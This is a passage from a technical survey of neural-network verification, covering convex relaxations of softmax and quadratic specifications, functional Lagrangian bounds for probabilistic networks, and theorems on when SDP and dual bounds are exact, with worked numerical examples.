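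$$\begin{aligned}\max\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad&(x_0,y,t)\in C,\\&x_{l+1}\in\mathrm{Relax}(h_l)(W_lx_l+b_l),\quad \underline x_l\le x_l\le\overline x_l,\end{aligned}$$

where $\mathrm{Relax}(h_l)$ is the triangle if the activation is a ReLU that can switch. The objective is linear and every constraint describes a convex set, so the problem is convex.

As with any relaxation, a negative optimum proves the specification. If a permitted input violated it, the input's triple $(x_0,y,F(x_0,y))$ would lie on the graph and therefore in $C$, so a positive $t$ would be feasible.

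When $S$ is a box, any $F$ with computable upper and lower limits satisfies the definition, because a large enough box encloses the graph of $F$. But with that enclosure, the program would only return the upper limit on $F$, without making further use of the network's layers. A useful $C$ has to follow the graph closely enough for the relations between outputs, or between inputs and outputs, to affect the bound.

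### Softmax: multiply out the denominator

A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $P(j|x)=e^{y_j}/\sum_ke^{y_k}$. The denominator is always positive, so multiplying the semantic-distance specification by it leaves an equivalent condition without fractions:

$$F(y)=\sum_j(d_j-\epsilon)\,e^{y_j}\le0.$$

Fixing $\epsilon$ in advance avoids products between the expected distance and the exponentials, which this step would create if the expected distance were itself a variable. But it also means that only the sign of the optimum has a direct meaning, so finding the smallest provable threshold takes several runs.

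Now replace each exponential by a variable $\alpha_j$. If $y_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the exponential curve lies below its chord, the straight line between its endpoints, so

$$e^{y_j}\le\alpha_j\le e^{l_j}+\frac{e^{u_j}-e^{l_j}}{u_j-l_j}\,(y_j-l_j).$$

These conditions are convex, and together with $t=\sum_j(d_j-\epsilon)\alpha_j$ they define $C$. Maximizing $t$ raises $\alpha_j$ to the chord when the coefficient $d_j-\epsilon$ is positive, as it is for labels farther than $\epsilon$ from the true label, and lowers $\alpha_j$ to the curve when the coefficient is negative, as it is for the true label and its close neighbours. Qin and colleagues replace the curve with tangents, $\alpha_j\ge e^\eta(1+y_j-\eta)$ for several points $\eta$, which turns the problem into a linear program.

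A classifier with two labels shows how loose the chord can be. Let the wrong label have distance 1 and set $\epsilon=\tfrac12$, so $F=\tfrac12(e^{y_2}-e^{y_1})$, with the true label first. Suppose the true label always scores 0.3 higher, so that $y_2=s$ and $y_1=s+0.3$, with $s$ anywhere between 0 and 2. The specification holds, and the true maximum of $F$ is $-0.17$. The limits on the two scores alone give an upper bound of 3.02. The convex program also uses the link between the scores and gives 0.28, which is much tighter but still too loose to prove the specification. The remaining error comes from the chord over $e^{y_2}$. If we split the range of $s$ at 1 and bound each half separately, the chords fit more closely and the larger of the two bounds is $-0.15$, which proves the specification.

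Dividing $F$ by $e^{y_1}$ avoids the error in this example. The sign of $F$ doesn't change, and the result depends only on the difference $y_2-y_1$, which is always $-0.3$, so nothing needs relaxing. Wei, Wu and colleagues start from such differences in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023). They bound each probability above by a concave function of the scores and below by a convex one, and some of their bounds are provably tighter than earlier linear bounds built from chords and tangents. Four years after Qin and colleagues' paper, they still described formal reasoning about softmax outputs as under-explored.

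### Quadratic specifications: bound every product

The energy specification is quadratic, and it involves the network's input as well as its output:

$$F=mg(h'-h)+\tfrac12mr^2\big(\omega'^2-\omega^2\big)\le0.$$

As in the SDP relaxation, the matrix $P=vv^\top$ holds the pairwise products of the entries of $v=(1,w,h,\omega,w',h',\omega')$, so $F=\sum_{a,b}Q_{ab}P_{ab}$ is linear in $P$ with fixed coefficients $Q_{ab}$.

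The limits on two variables $a$ and $b$ also limit their product. Since $a-l_a$ and $b-l_b$ are both non-negative, so is $(a-l_a)(b-l_b)$, and multiplying out gives a lower bound on $ab$. The other three pairings work the same way:

$$\begin{aligned}P_{ab}&\ge l_ba+l_ab-l_al_b,&\qquad P_{ab}&\ge u_ba+u_ab-u_au_b,\\P_{ab}&\le u_ba+l_ab-l_au_b,&\qquad P_{ab}&\le l_ba+u_ab-u_al_b.\end{aligned}$$

For a square, both upper bounds become the chord $(l_a+u_a)a-l_au_a$, and Qin and colleagues add the lower bound $P_{aa}\ge a^2$. They also require $P-vv^\top$ to be positive semidefinite, as SDP verifiers do for products of neurons. Here $P$ covers only the network's inputs and outputs, and the hidden ReLUs still use the triangle relaxation.

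In the energy formula, $\omega'^2$ has a positive coefficient and rises to its chord, while $\omega^2$ has a negative one and falls to its curve. If $\omega'$ lies between $l'$ and $u'$, the program therefore maximizes

$$mg(h'-h)+\tfrac12mr^2\big[(l'+u')\omega'-l'u'-\omega^2\big].$$

The chord exceeds the square by at most $(u'-l')^2/4$. For a half-metre pendulum whose predicted angular velocity lies between 2.8 and 3.2 radians per second, this adds at most 0.005 joules per kilogram to the bound. To verify the specification, the predicted energy loss must be at least as large as this error plus any error the triangles add.

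A pendulum near rest loses almost no energy at each step, so even a small prediction error can violate the inequality, which requires that the predicted energy not exceed the current energy. At exact rest the pendulum already has its lowest possible energy, so any other physically possible prediction violates it. Control engineers face the same difficulty when they prove stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity $V$ that must fall at every step. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) allow $V$ to rise at each step by less than a small positive tolerance.

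The semidefinite condition does not tighten the energy bound as written. The formula contains no product of two different variables, so we can set each off-diagonal entry $P_{ij}$ to $v_iv_j$. $P-vv^\top$ is then a diagonal matrix with no negative entries, so it is positive semidefinite. Qin and colleagues nevertheless report that the condition let them verify up to 4.8% more test points, which the printed formula doesn't explain.

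It does matter when different variables multiply each other. Two masses joined by a spring store energy proportional to $(a-b)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are their displacements, and an energy specification subtracts the current energy. Let both displacements range from $-1$ to 1 and maximize $-(a-b)^2=2ab-a^2-b^2$, whose true maximum is 0. At $a=b=0$, the product bounds allow $P_{ab}=1$ while both squares are 0, so they give an upper bound of 2. The semidefinite condition implies

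$$P_{aa}-2P_{ab}+P_{bb}\ge(a-b)^2,$$

which brings the bound down to exactly 0.

This condition takes a lot of computation because the table grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs. Qin and colleagues solved the energy problems for a network with only 120 parameters, using software much slower than their linear programming solver. The linear programs for softmax took 3 to 10 seconds per image on a network with 860,000 parameters.

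Some specifications need both constructions. Qin and colleagues also consider a classifier that must never become completely certain, so that the entropy of its probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) stays above some level $H$. With $S_e=\sum_je^{y_j}$, multiplying out the denominator gives

$$H S_e+\sum_jy_je^{y_j}-S_e\log S_e\le0.$$

Chords bound the exponentials, and the product rules then bound each $y_je^{y_j}$. (Their appendix omits the factor $S_e$ before the logarithm, which changes the property.)

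### Why products of probabilities loosen the bound

For digit sums, Qin and colleagues say only that a similar procedure applies. With two images whose scores are $y$ and $y'$, multiplying by both softmax denominators gives

$$\sum_{j,k}\big(|j+k-i_1-i_2|-\epsilon\big)\,e^{y_j+y'_k}\le0.$$

This sum has 100 exponentials, and with $N$ images it has $10^N$. The program must also contain a relaxed copy of the network for each image.

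The direct approach is to bound each exponential from above with a chord, but this bound is looser here because each exponent is a sum of scores and has a wider range. If every score can vary by 1, the chord for a single score's exponential exceeds the curve by at most 0.21 times the curve's lowest value. A sum of two scores can vary by 2, and the largest gap rises to 1.5 times the lowest value. With four images, the sum can vary by 4 and the largest gap is 22 times the lowest value.

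Separate chords also lose the relations between terms. The products $e^{y_3+y'_5}$ and $e^{y_3+y'_9}$ share the factor $e^{y_3}$, so a change in $y_3$ multiplies both by the same amount. The relaxation lets each product vary separately between its curve and its chord, so the total can reach its maximum with one product at the top of its range and the other at the bottom.

Qin and colleagues suspected that products of probabilities loosened their digit-sum bounds, and suggested signomial relaxations to tighten them. A signomial is a weighted sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is the form above. If all the weights are positive, minimizing it is a convex problem, but digit sums have weights of both signs. Chandrasekaran and Shah (2014), in *Relative Entropy Relaxations for Signomial Optimization*, give a hierarchy of convex relaxations for the general case. These treat the exponentials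 jointly, so they could preserve some of the relations between them that are lost when each is bounded by its own chord.

### The specification as part of the network

Later verifiers don't need a separate enclosure for the specification. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) write the network $f$ and the specification $s$ as one function $s(f(x))$ and bound the whole computation. Their method relaxes multiplications and other nonlinear operations wherever they occur, and splits ranges where the bound is too loose, as in the two-label example. In one application, they check a network for controlling electric power flow against nonlinear constraints. Li and colleagues build the Lyapunov condition into the computation in the same way. Replacing $V$ with the pendulum's energy would give the 2019 inequality with a tolerance.

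The field's common query language, VNN-LIB, still restricts how users can state such properties. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a version in which a query can apply one network several times. Digit sums require this, and the first version did not support it directly. The new version's arithmetic is limited to sums, differences and products, so users can write the energy inequality as a query, but they have to include the softmax in the network file to state a limit on semantic distance.

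## Functional multipliers for probabilistic specifications

The specifications so far cover networks that return one fixed output for each input, but some networks are random. In a Bayesian neural network, training produces a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each. A network with Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of neurons every time it runs. The input can also be random, for example when a sensor adds noise. In these cases, the specification has to be about the distribution of the outputs.

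Berrada and colleagues start from a set $\mathcal P_0$ of input distributions. The network $\phi$ turns an input distribution $p_0$ into an output distribution $\phi(p_0)$, and a function $\psi$ turns that distribution into a number. The specification is

$$\psi(\phi(p_0))\le0\quad\text{for every }p_0\in\mathcal P_0.$$

An ordinary set of permitted inputs is a special case, in which each $p_0$ puts all its probability on one point.

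One specification of this kind concerns images unlike the training data, such as letters shown to a digit classifier. The classifier should not be confident about them, so the expected probability of every label must stay below a threshold for every noise distribution in a given set. Another specification requires a classifier's expected uncertainty to increase with the noise on its input.

For classification, the specification has to average the softmax probabilities rather than the scores, because a Bayesian network predicts by averaging probabilities. The two averages can favor different labels. Suppose the wrong label scores 10 points higher than the right one in one draw of the weights and 2 points lower in two others. Its average score is 2 points higher, but its average probability is 0.41, so the network answers correctly.

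### Why the worst draw says little

Treating the random weights as extra inputs that an adversary controls, and then applying the earlier methods, gives a valid but usually useless bound. For example, a network might add up 100 neurons, 50 with value 1 and 50 with value $-1$, where dropout keeps each neuron with probability one half. The expected output is 0. The worst draw keeps every positive neuron and drops every negative one, which gives 50, but its probability is $2^{-100}$. With Gaussian weights there is no worst draw, because the weights can be arbitrarily large.

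Other formulations use probabilities. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe under one given input distribution. *BaB-prob* (2025) applies branch and bound to problems of this type. Berrada and colleagues instead look for the worst distribution in a set.

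In 2020, Wicker and colleagues considered the probability that a Bayesian network with randomly drawn weights is safe on all permitted inputs at once. This is a stricter requirement than safety of the averaged prediction. If three equally likely networks each fail on a different input, no draw is safe everywhere, but at least two of the three are right on any given input, so the averaged prediction can still be safe. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) tightened the bounds on this probability by up to 40%.

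### The first attempt, in 2018

DeepMind researchers had already extended the 2018 dual to one kind of random network. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, considered decoders, which are networks that receive an ordinary input $x$ and a vector $\zeta$ of standard normal random numbers. They required a linear specification to hold with high probability over $\zeta$ for every permitted $x$:

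$$\Pr\big(F(x,\zeta)\ge0\big)\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x\in S.$$

The method first restricts $\zeta$ to a box $B$, which makes intermediate bounds possible. It then applies the 2018 dual but leaves $\zeta$ free. Since $\zeta$ enters through the first affine map, the resulting bound on $F$ has the form $a+v^\top\zeta$, where $a$ and $v$ depend on the multipliers. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, so with $N$ for a standard normal variable,

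$$\Pr\big(F(x,\zeta)\ge0\big)\le\Pr\big(N\ge-a/\|v\|\big)+\Pr(\zeta\notin B).$$

If $a=-3$, $\|v\|=1$ and the box $B$ keeps each of ten random numbers within four standard deviations of its mean, the two terms are 0.0013 and 0.0006, so the specification fails with probability at most 0.002. A larger box reduces the second term but loosens the intermediate bounds. The method therefore uses gradient descent to optimize the box and the multipliers together, which is a nonconvex problem.

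The team tested this on a neural process, a network that predicts a random function from a few of its values. They had trained it on cumulative distribution functions, which always rise. For successive narrow input intervals, they computed limits that the prediction stays within with probability at least 99%, and these limits rose along the curve as expected. Rising limits do not prove that each sampled function rises, but the framework can express that property by comparing two inputs under the same $\zeta$.

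The general 2021 method handles random weights, sets of input distributions, and specifications on an expected softmax probability. The 2018 method handled none of these, and its specification was a linear inequality.

### A multiplier for every activation value

Let $p_k$ be the distribution of the activations at layer $k$, and let $\pi_k(y\mid x)$ be the probability density with which the next step of the network turns $x$ into $y$. The random draws at different layers must be independent, and the activations at layer $k$ must lie in a known box $\mathcal X_k$. Consecutive distributions then satisfy

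$$p_{k+1}(y)=\int\pi_k(y\mid x)\,p_k(x)\,dx\quad\text{for every }y\in\mathcal X_{k+1}.$$

These constraints are linear in the distributions, however nonlinear the network is. There is one constraint for each possible value $y$, and each gets its own multiplier. The multipliers for a layer therefore form a function $\lambda_{k+1}(y)$, which Berrada and colleagues call a functional multiplier. Adding up the penalties over all $y$ gives a difference of two averages:

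$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_k}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k(x)}[\lambda_{k+1}(y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim p_{k+1}}[\lambda_{k+1}(y)].$$

As in the 2018 dual, the terms now separate by layer. A hidden layer's distribution $p_k$ appears only in the average of

$$r_k(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k(x)}[\lambda_{k+1}(y)]-\lambda_k(x).$$

With the constraints gone, $p_k$ can be any distribution on $\mathcal X_k$. An average never exceeds the largest value, so the best $p_k$ puts all its probability on a single point where $r_k$ is largest. The search over distributions becomes a search over activation vectors. If the specification is an expected value, $\psi(p)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p}[c(y)]$, the output layer simplifies in the same way, and the dual bound for $K$ layers is

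$$g(\lambda)=\max_{p_0\in\mathcal P_0}\mathbb E_{x\sim p_0}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0(x)}[\lambda_1(y)]+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\max_{x\in\mathcal X_k}r_k(x)+\max_{y\in\mathcal X_K}\big(c(y)-\lambda_K(y)\big).$$

Only the first term still involves a set of distributions.

The main theorem has two parts. First, by weak duality, $g(\lambda)$ is a valid upper bound for any functions $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$.

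The second part gives a choice that makes the bound exact when $\psi$ is an expected value. It works backwards from the output:

$$\lambda_K^*(y)=c(y),\qquad\lambda_k^*(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k(x)}\big[\lambda_{k+1}^*(y)\big].$$

Here $\lambda_k^*(x)$ is the expected final value of $c$ when the activations at layer $k$ are $x$. Every $r_k$ and the last term are then zero, and the first term is the true maximum.

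This choice doesn't make verification easier. In a network without randomness, $\lambda_1^*$ is the specification applied to the output of the remaining layers, so maximizing the first term is the original NP-hard problem. In a random network, computing $\lambda_1^*$ at even one point means averaging over the random weights of every later layer. A practical method has to choose simpler functions that keep the maxima manageable and accept a looser bound.

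### The paper's example, reworked

Berrada and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two random variables. $X_0$ has mean 0, variance 1 and values in $[-1,1]$. Given $X_0$, the variable $X_1$ is normal with mean $X_0^2$ and variance 1, truncated to $[0,1]$. The task is to bound $\mathbb E[e^{-X_1}]$ from above.

A variable in $[-1,1]$ has variance 1 only if it always equals $1$ or $-1$, so $X_0$ is a fair coin flip and $X_0^2=1$. For any function $\lambda$, the bound is

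$$\max_{0\le x\le1}\big(e^{-x}-\lambda(x)\big)+\mathbb E[\lambda(X_1)].$$

With $\lambda=0$ this gives 1, the worst case over $X_1$. For a linear multiplier $\lambda(x)=\theta x$, the function $e^{-x}-\theta x$ is convex and reaches its maximum at 0 or 1, so the bound becomes

$$\max\big(1,\;e^{-1}-\theta\big)+\theta\,\mathbb E[X_1].$$

The best choice makes the two candidates equal, at $\theta=e^{-1}-1\approx-0.63$, and the bound is then $1-0.63\,\mathbb E[X_1]$.

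The paper takes $\mathbb E[X_1]$ to be $X_0^2=1$ and prints a bound of about 0.37, which is $e^{-1}$. On the usual definition of a truncated normal variable, $X_0^2$ is the mean before truncation. Cutting off everything above 1 and below 0 lowers the mean to

$$\mathbb E[X_1]=1-\frac{\varphi(0)-\varphi(1)}{\Phi(1)-\Phi(0)}\approx0.54,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The best linear multiplier then gives about 0.66.

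The exact value is $\mathbb E[e^{-X_1}]=e^{-1/2}\approx0.607$, because $e^{-x}\varphi(x-1)=e^{-1/2}\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(x-1)$ have the same integral from 0 to 1. The printed 0.37 is too low to be an upper bound under this definition, but the theorem is unaffected. A quadratic multiplier gives a bound much closer to the exact value than a linear one does. With $\lambda(x)=-0.943x+0.320x^2$ and $\mathbb E[X_1^2]\approx0.371$, the bound is 0.609.

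### Linear and quadratic multipliers

Simple multiplier functions recover the earlier methods. The average of a linear function depends only on the mean, so a linear multiplier $\lambda_k(x)=\theta_k^\top x$ penalizes neighbouring layers only when their means disagree. For an ordinary network, with each affine map and each activation counted as a separate step, the inner problems are the same as those of the 2018 dual. A quadratic multiplier also penalizes disagreement between average products of neuron values, which the SDP relaxation tracks.

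The two-ReLU network $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, with $z_1=x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2$, shows the progression. Place one functional multiplier on $(z_1,z_2)$. The bound is the maximum of $\lambda(z_1,z_2)$ over the input box, plus the maximum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)-\lambda(z_1,z_2)$ over $-2\le z_1,z_2\le2$:

| $\lambda(z_1,z_2)$ | input term | ReLU term | bound |
|---|---|---|---|
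| $0$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $\tfrac12(z_1+z_2)$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $\tfrac12(z_1+z_2)+0.177\,(z_1^2+z_2^2)$ | 1.71 | 0.71 | 2.41 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The second row gives the linear program's optimum, and the third gives the SDP's. The last row uses the exact multiplier, and its input term is the original problem.

*Verifying Probabilistic Specifications with Functional Lagrangians* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, gives the precise conditions for equivalence with the SDP on deeper ReLU networks. Each step must contain an affine map together with its ReLUs, and the multipliers must be quadratic for the hidden layers and linear for the output layer. The inner problems must also be relaxed to SDPs, one per pair of adjacent layers, as in the decomposition that Boyer and colleagues use. The multipliers penalize disagreement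 between neighbouring matrices, and a matrix completion theorem shows that the small SDPs together are as tight as the single large one. Solving the inner problems exactly could give a tighter bound but is intractable in general.

The earlier version also used small ReLU networks as multipliers. Gradient ascent solved the inner problems approximately during the search, and a mixed-integer solver computed the final value. As with SDP-FO, only the final evaluation has to be rigorous.

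### Random weights

Linear multipliers need very little extra work when the weights are random. Suppose a step applies an activation $s$ and then a random affine map with weights $W$ and bias $b$. Its inner problem is

$$\max_{x\in\mathcal X_k}\;\big(\mathbb E[W]^\top\theta_{k+1}\big)^\top s(x)+\theta_{k+1}^\top\mathbb E[b]-\theta_k^\top x.$$

This is the 2018 calculation with the fixed weights replaced by averages, and it still splits into one problem per neuron. Quadratic multipliers also require the variances of the weights, and exponential ones require averages of exponentials. Both quantities have formulas for Gaussian weights and for dropout. Berrada and colleagues avoid estimating these averages from samples because the result would hold only with some probability.

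The boxes $\mathcal X_k$ cause more trouble because they must contain the activations for every possible draw, which is impossible for Gaussian weights. The experiments with Bayesian networks therefore truncate each weight's distribution at three standard deviations. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, object that the resulting certificate covers only a small part of the original distribution. A single normal weight stays within three standard deviations 99.7% of the time, but 2,500 independent weights all do so only about 0.1% of the time, the same figure Adams and colleagues give for a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons. The certificate is valid for the truncated network but guarantees almost nothing about the original one, since the other 99.9% of the probability could produce any output. Truncating at about 4.6 standard deviations would keep 99% of the probability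 for 2,500 weights, but the boxes would be wider and the bound looser.

BNN-DP avoids truncation. It follows the backward recursion for $\lambda_k^*$ directly, but at each layer it bounds the function above and below with piecewise-linear functions. On the unbounded regions, it relies on Gaussian probabilities shrinking faster than a linear function grows. Adams and colleagues report bounds up to four orders of magnitude tighter than those of the functional Lagrangian, and attribute the difference to that method's use of the worst combination of weights at each layer. With linear multipliers, however, the inner problems use average weights, so the worst combinations enter through the boxes.

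The two methods are closely related. Let $V_k$ be upper bounds that satisfy $c\le V_K$ and $\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k(x)}[V_{k+1}(y)]\le V_k(x)$ everywhere. Taking $\lambda_k=V_k$ makes every term of $g$ after the first at most zero, so the first term alone is a valid bound. The functional Lagrangian doesn't require these inequalities. If one fails, the method adds its largest violation to the bound.

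### Exponential multipliers for noisy inputs

Linear and quadratic multipliers use only the mean and variance of the input noise. They cannot exploit the knowledge that large noise values are very rare. Berrada and colleagues consider inputs $m+\omega$ with a fixed centre $m$ and independent noise components that have mean zero and are sub-Gaussian:

$$\mathbb E[e^{t\omega_i}]\le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\quad\text{for every number }t.$$

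This condition limits how much probability the noise can put on large values. Normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies it, and so does any mean-zero noise confined to $[-\sigma,\sigma]$.

To use the condition, they add an exponential to the first multiplier, $\lambda_1(y)=\alpha^\top y+\exp(\gamma^\top y+\kappa)$. If the first step is the affine map $Wx+b$, independence turns the average of the exponential into a product of one-dimensional averages, each of which the condition bounds. This gives

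$$\mathbb E[\lambda_1]\le\alpha^\top(Wm+b)+\exp\!\Big(\gamma^\top(Wm+b)+\kappa+\tfrac12\sigma^2\|W^\top\gamma\|^2\Big)$$

for every noise distribution in the class. (The paper's formula omits $\gamma^\top Wm$ from the exponent, which is correct only when that term is zero.)

A one-dimensional example shows what the exponential adds. Suppose a noisy input $\omega$ lies in $[-1,1]$ with $\sigma=0.25$, and we want an upper bound on the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(\omega-0.5)$. The worst case is 0.5. The best linear multiplier gives a bound of 0.25, and the best quadratic one gives 0.029, using the fact that the variance is at most $\sigma^2$. The exponential multiplier $\lambda(\omega)=Ae^{t\omega}$, with $t=9.66$ and $A=0.0003$, touches the graph of the ReLU from above and gives 0.006.

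In a network, the next layer's inner problem subtracts the same exponential. The exponential acts on a weighted sum of all the neurons, so the problem no longer splits by neuron. The method restores the split by replacing the exponential with one of its tangents, which keeps the bound valid because the tangent lies below the exponential. The search optimizes the tangent along with the other multipliers.

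### The softmax step

When the specification limits an expected softmax probability, the last term of the dual becomes

$$\max_{l\le y\le u}\;w^\top\mathrm{softmax}(y)-\theta^\top y,$$

where $y$ holds the scores of the $d$ labels, $l$ and $u$ are their limits, and $w$ picks out the label in question. This function can have several peaks, so gradient ascent may miss the highest one and give a false certificate.

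Berrada and colleagues solve the problem exactly by enumeration. At the maximum, each score is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or strictly between them, so there are $3^d$ cases. Within a case, the slope must be zero in the direction of every free score. If $P_i$ is the softmax probability of label $i$ and $\rho=w^\top\mathrm{softmax}(y)$, this means

$$P_i\,(w_i-\rho)=\theta_i.$$

Once $\rho$ is known, these equations determine the probabilities of the free labels. Substituting those probabilities into the definition of $\rho$ gives a polynomial equation in $\rho$ whose degree is at most one more than the number of free scores. Each root gives a candidate, and the best candidate over all cases is the global maximum.

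The paper states the running time as $O(3^d)$ for $d$ labels, but its appendix gives $O(d\,3^d)$. The number of cases does not depend on the size of the network. Ten labels give 59,049 cases, which a cluster can check in parallel within milliseconds. With 1,000 labels, there would be about $10^{477}$ cases.

The earlier version of the paper has an approximate alternative for larger label sets. It divides the range of the softmax probability into slices. For a slice from $t$ to $t'$, it replaces the probability with $t'$ and maximizes $-\theta^\top y$ subject to the probability being at least $t$. That condition is convex in the scores, so each slice is easy to solve. The largest result across the slices is a valid upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most the width of one slice.

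## What has been proved about tightness

Exact verification is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time bound can be exact for every network unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Theorems about tightness therefore make assumptions about the network, the permitted inputs or both.

### One hidden layer of smooth neurons

In 2018 Dvijotham and colleagues proved two results for networks with a single hidden layer. The permitted inputs form a Euclidean ball, so the squared changes to the input may add up to at most $\epsilon^2$. Write $W_i$ for row $i$ of the weight matrix and $c_i$ for the weight of neuron $i$ in the specification. Apart from a constant, the problem is

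$$\max_{\|x-x^{\mathrm{nom}}\|\le\epsilon}F(x),\qquad F(x)=\sum_i c_i\,h(W_ix+b_i).$$

The slope of the activation $h$ must change at a limited rate. The sigmoid and tanh qualify, but the ReLU does not, because its slope jumps at zero.

For a small enough ball, a simple iteration finds the exact worst case. It starts at $x^{\mathrm{nom}}$, computes the gradient of $F$ at the current point, and moves to the point on the ball's surface that lies in the gradient's direction from the centre:

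$$x\;\leftarrow\;x^{\mathrm{nom}}+\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla F(x)}{\|\nabla F(x)\|}.$$

Let $G$ be the length of the gradient at the centre, and let $M$ bound how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. The theorem holds for $\epsilon<G/(2M)$. Dvijotham and colleagues derive it from a result by Polyak on optimization over small balls, but it can also be proved directly. Inside the ball, the gradient's length is at least $G-M\epsilon$, so it is never zero and the maximum lies on the surface. At the maximum, the displacement from the centre must point along the gradient, so the maximum is a fixed point of the iteration. Each step also shrinks the distance between any two points by a factor of at least $(G-M\epsilon)/(M\epsilon)$, which exceeds 1 when $\epsilon<G/(2M)$. The maximum is therefore the only fixed point, and the iteration converges to it.

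For example, replacing the ReLUs of the two-ReLU network with tanh gives $\tanh(x_1+x_2)+\tanh(x_1-x_2)$. With the ball centred at zero, $G=2$ and $M\approx1.54$, so the guarantee holds up to a radius of 0.65. At $\epsilon=0.5$, the iteration takes one step to reach $(0.5,0)$, where the function attains its exact maximum of $2\tanh0.5\approx0.924$.

The other result holds for every radius but is only approximate. It replaces each activation with its second-order Taylor polynomial around the centre. Maximizing the resulting quadratic function over a ball is a trust-region problem, which a small semidefinite program solves exactly. If $\eta_i$ is the largest absolute value of neuron $i$'s third derivative, the answer differs from the true maximum by at most $\kappa\epsilon^3$, where

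$$\kappa=\frac16\sum_i|c_i|\,\eta_i\,\|W_i\|^3.$$

(The paper omits the absolute value of $c_i$. Without it, the errors of different neurons could appear to cancel.) The quadratic answer can be too low, so the certified bound is that answer plus $\kappa\epsilon^3$. In the tanh example, $\kappa\approx1.89$, so at $\epsilon=0.5$ the quadratic answer is 1 and the certified bound is 1.24. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the added term is only 0.002.

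The ball is a poor fit for most robustness specifications, which permit a box of inputs. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the smallest ball containing the box has a radius 28 times the per-pixel limit. The error term is then about 22,000 times larger than for a ball whose radius equals that limit.

### A condition for ReLU networks

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) proved DeepMind's next exactness result in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*. It covers ReLU networks of any depth with inputs in a box. They start from the quadratic description of the ReLU that the SDP relaxation uses, attach multipliers to the quadratic constraints, and keep each activation within its limits. They also require the multipliers to make the Lagrangian concave in the activations, so that its maximum is easy to find.

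Their theorem tells us when the best such bound equals the true maximum. Suppose an attack has found a local maximum $x^*$ of a network with one hidden layer. Let $g$ be the gradient there, $\epsilon_j$ half the width of the permitted range of input $j$, and $s_i=|W_ix^*+b_i|$ the distance of neuron $i$'s input from the bend of the ReLU. No $s_i$ may be zero. The bound is exact, and $x^*$ is the global maximum, if the matrix

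$$\operatorname{diag}\!\Big(\frac{|g_j|}{\epsilon_j}\Big)-W^\top\operatorname{diag}\!\Big(\frac{\max(c_i,0)}{2s_i}\Big)W$$

is positive semidefinite. Checking this takes one attack, one gradient and one smallest eigenvalue.

The positive part of the matrix is large when every input strongly affects the specification and the permitted changes are small. The subtracted part is large when neurons with positive weights are close to their bends. Neurons with negative weights do not contribute to it, because $-\mathrm{ReLU}$ is concave and cannot create false local maxima.

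For a single ReLU whose input ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the condition reduces to $-l\le3u$. We can compute the SDP bound by hand in this case, and if only the input has limits, the bound is exact if and only if the condition holds. With $l=-5$ and $u=1$ the condition fails, and the bound is 1.125 instead of 1. Adding a limit on the output would make the bound exact here even though the condition fails, so the condition is sufficient for exactness but not always necessary.

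The two-ReLU network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ fails the test. At its maximum $(1,0)$, the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero although both ReLUs depend on $x_2$, so the matrix has a $-1$ on its diagonal. Any one-layer network fails in the same way if an input has zero gradient at the worst point but feeds a neuron with positive weight.

Deeper networks need a similar inequality at every layer, with two adjustable numbers per layer that trade one inequality off against the next. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that networks trained on adversarial examples are likely to meet this condition, because other researchers had found that such training makes a network more nearly linear around its inputs. They don't measure how often the condition holds. A single neuron close to its bend can make it fail, since $s_i$ appears in a denominator, and an image classifier has thousands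 of neurons.

The PGD-SDP solver simplifies the relaxation further. Instead of requiring a matrix to be positive semidefinite, it requires each diagonal entry to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This condition, called diagonal dominance, implies positive semidefiniteness, and the solver can enforce it at each step with a formula, without computing eigenvalues. The simplification can loosen the bound, but a separate theorem shows that the solver's bound is still exact if the matrices in the layer conditions are also diagonally dominant.

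### Exactness and depth in the SDP

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies the SDP on a different problem, which is to find the smallest change to an input $\hat x$ that brings the output of the last hidden layer within a distance $\rho$ of a chosen target $\hat z$. The SDP gives a lower bound on the size of that change. Zhang calls the SDP tight only if its solution is unique and is a genuine table of products, because the solution then also gives the best attack.

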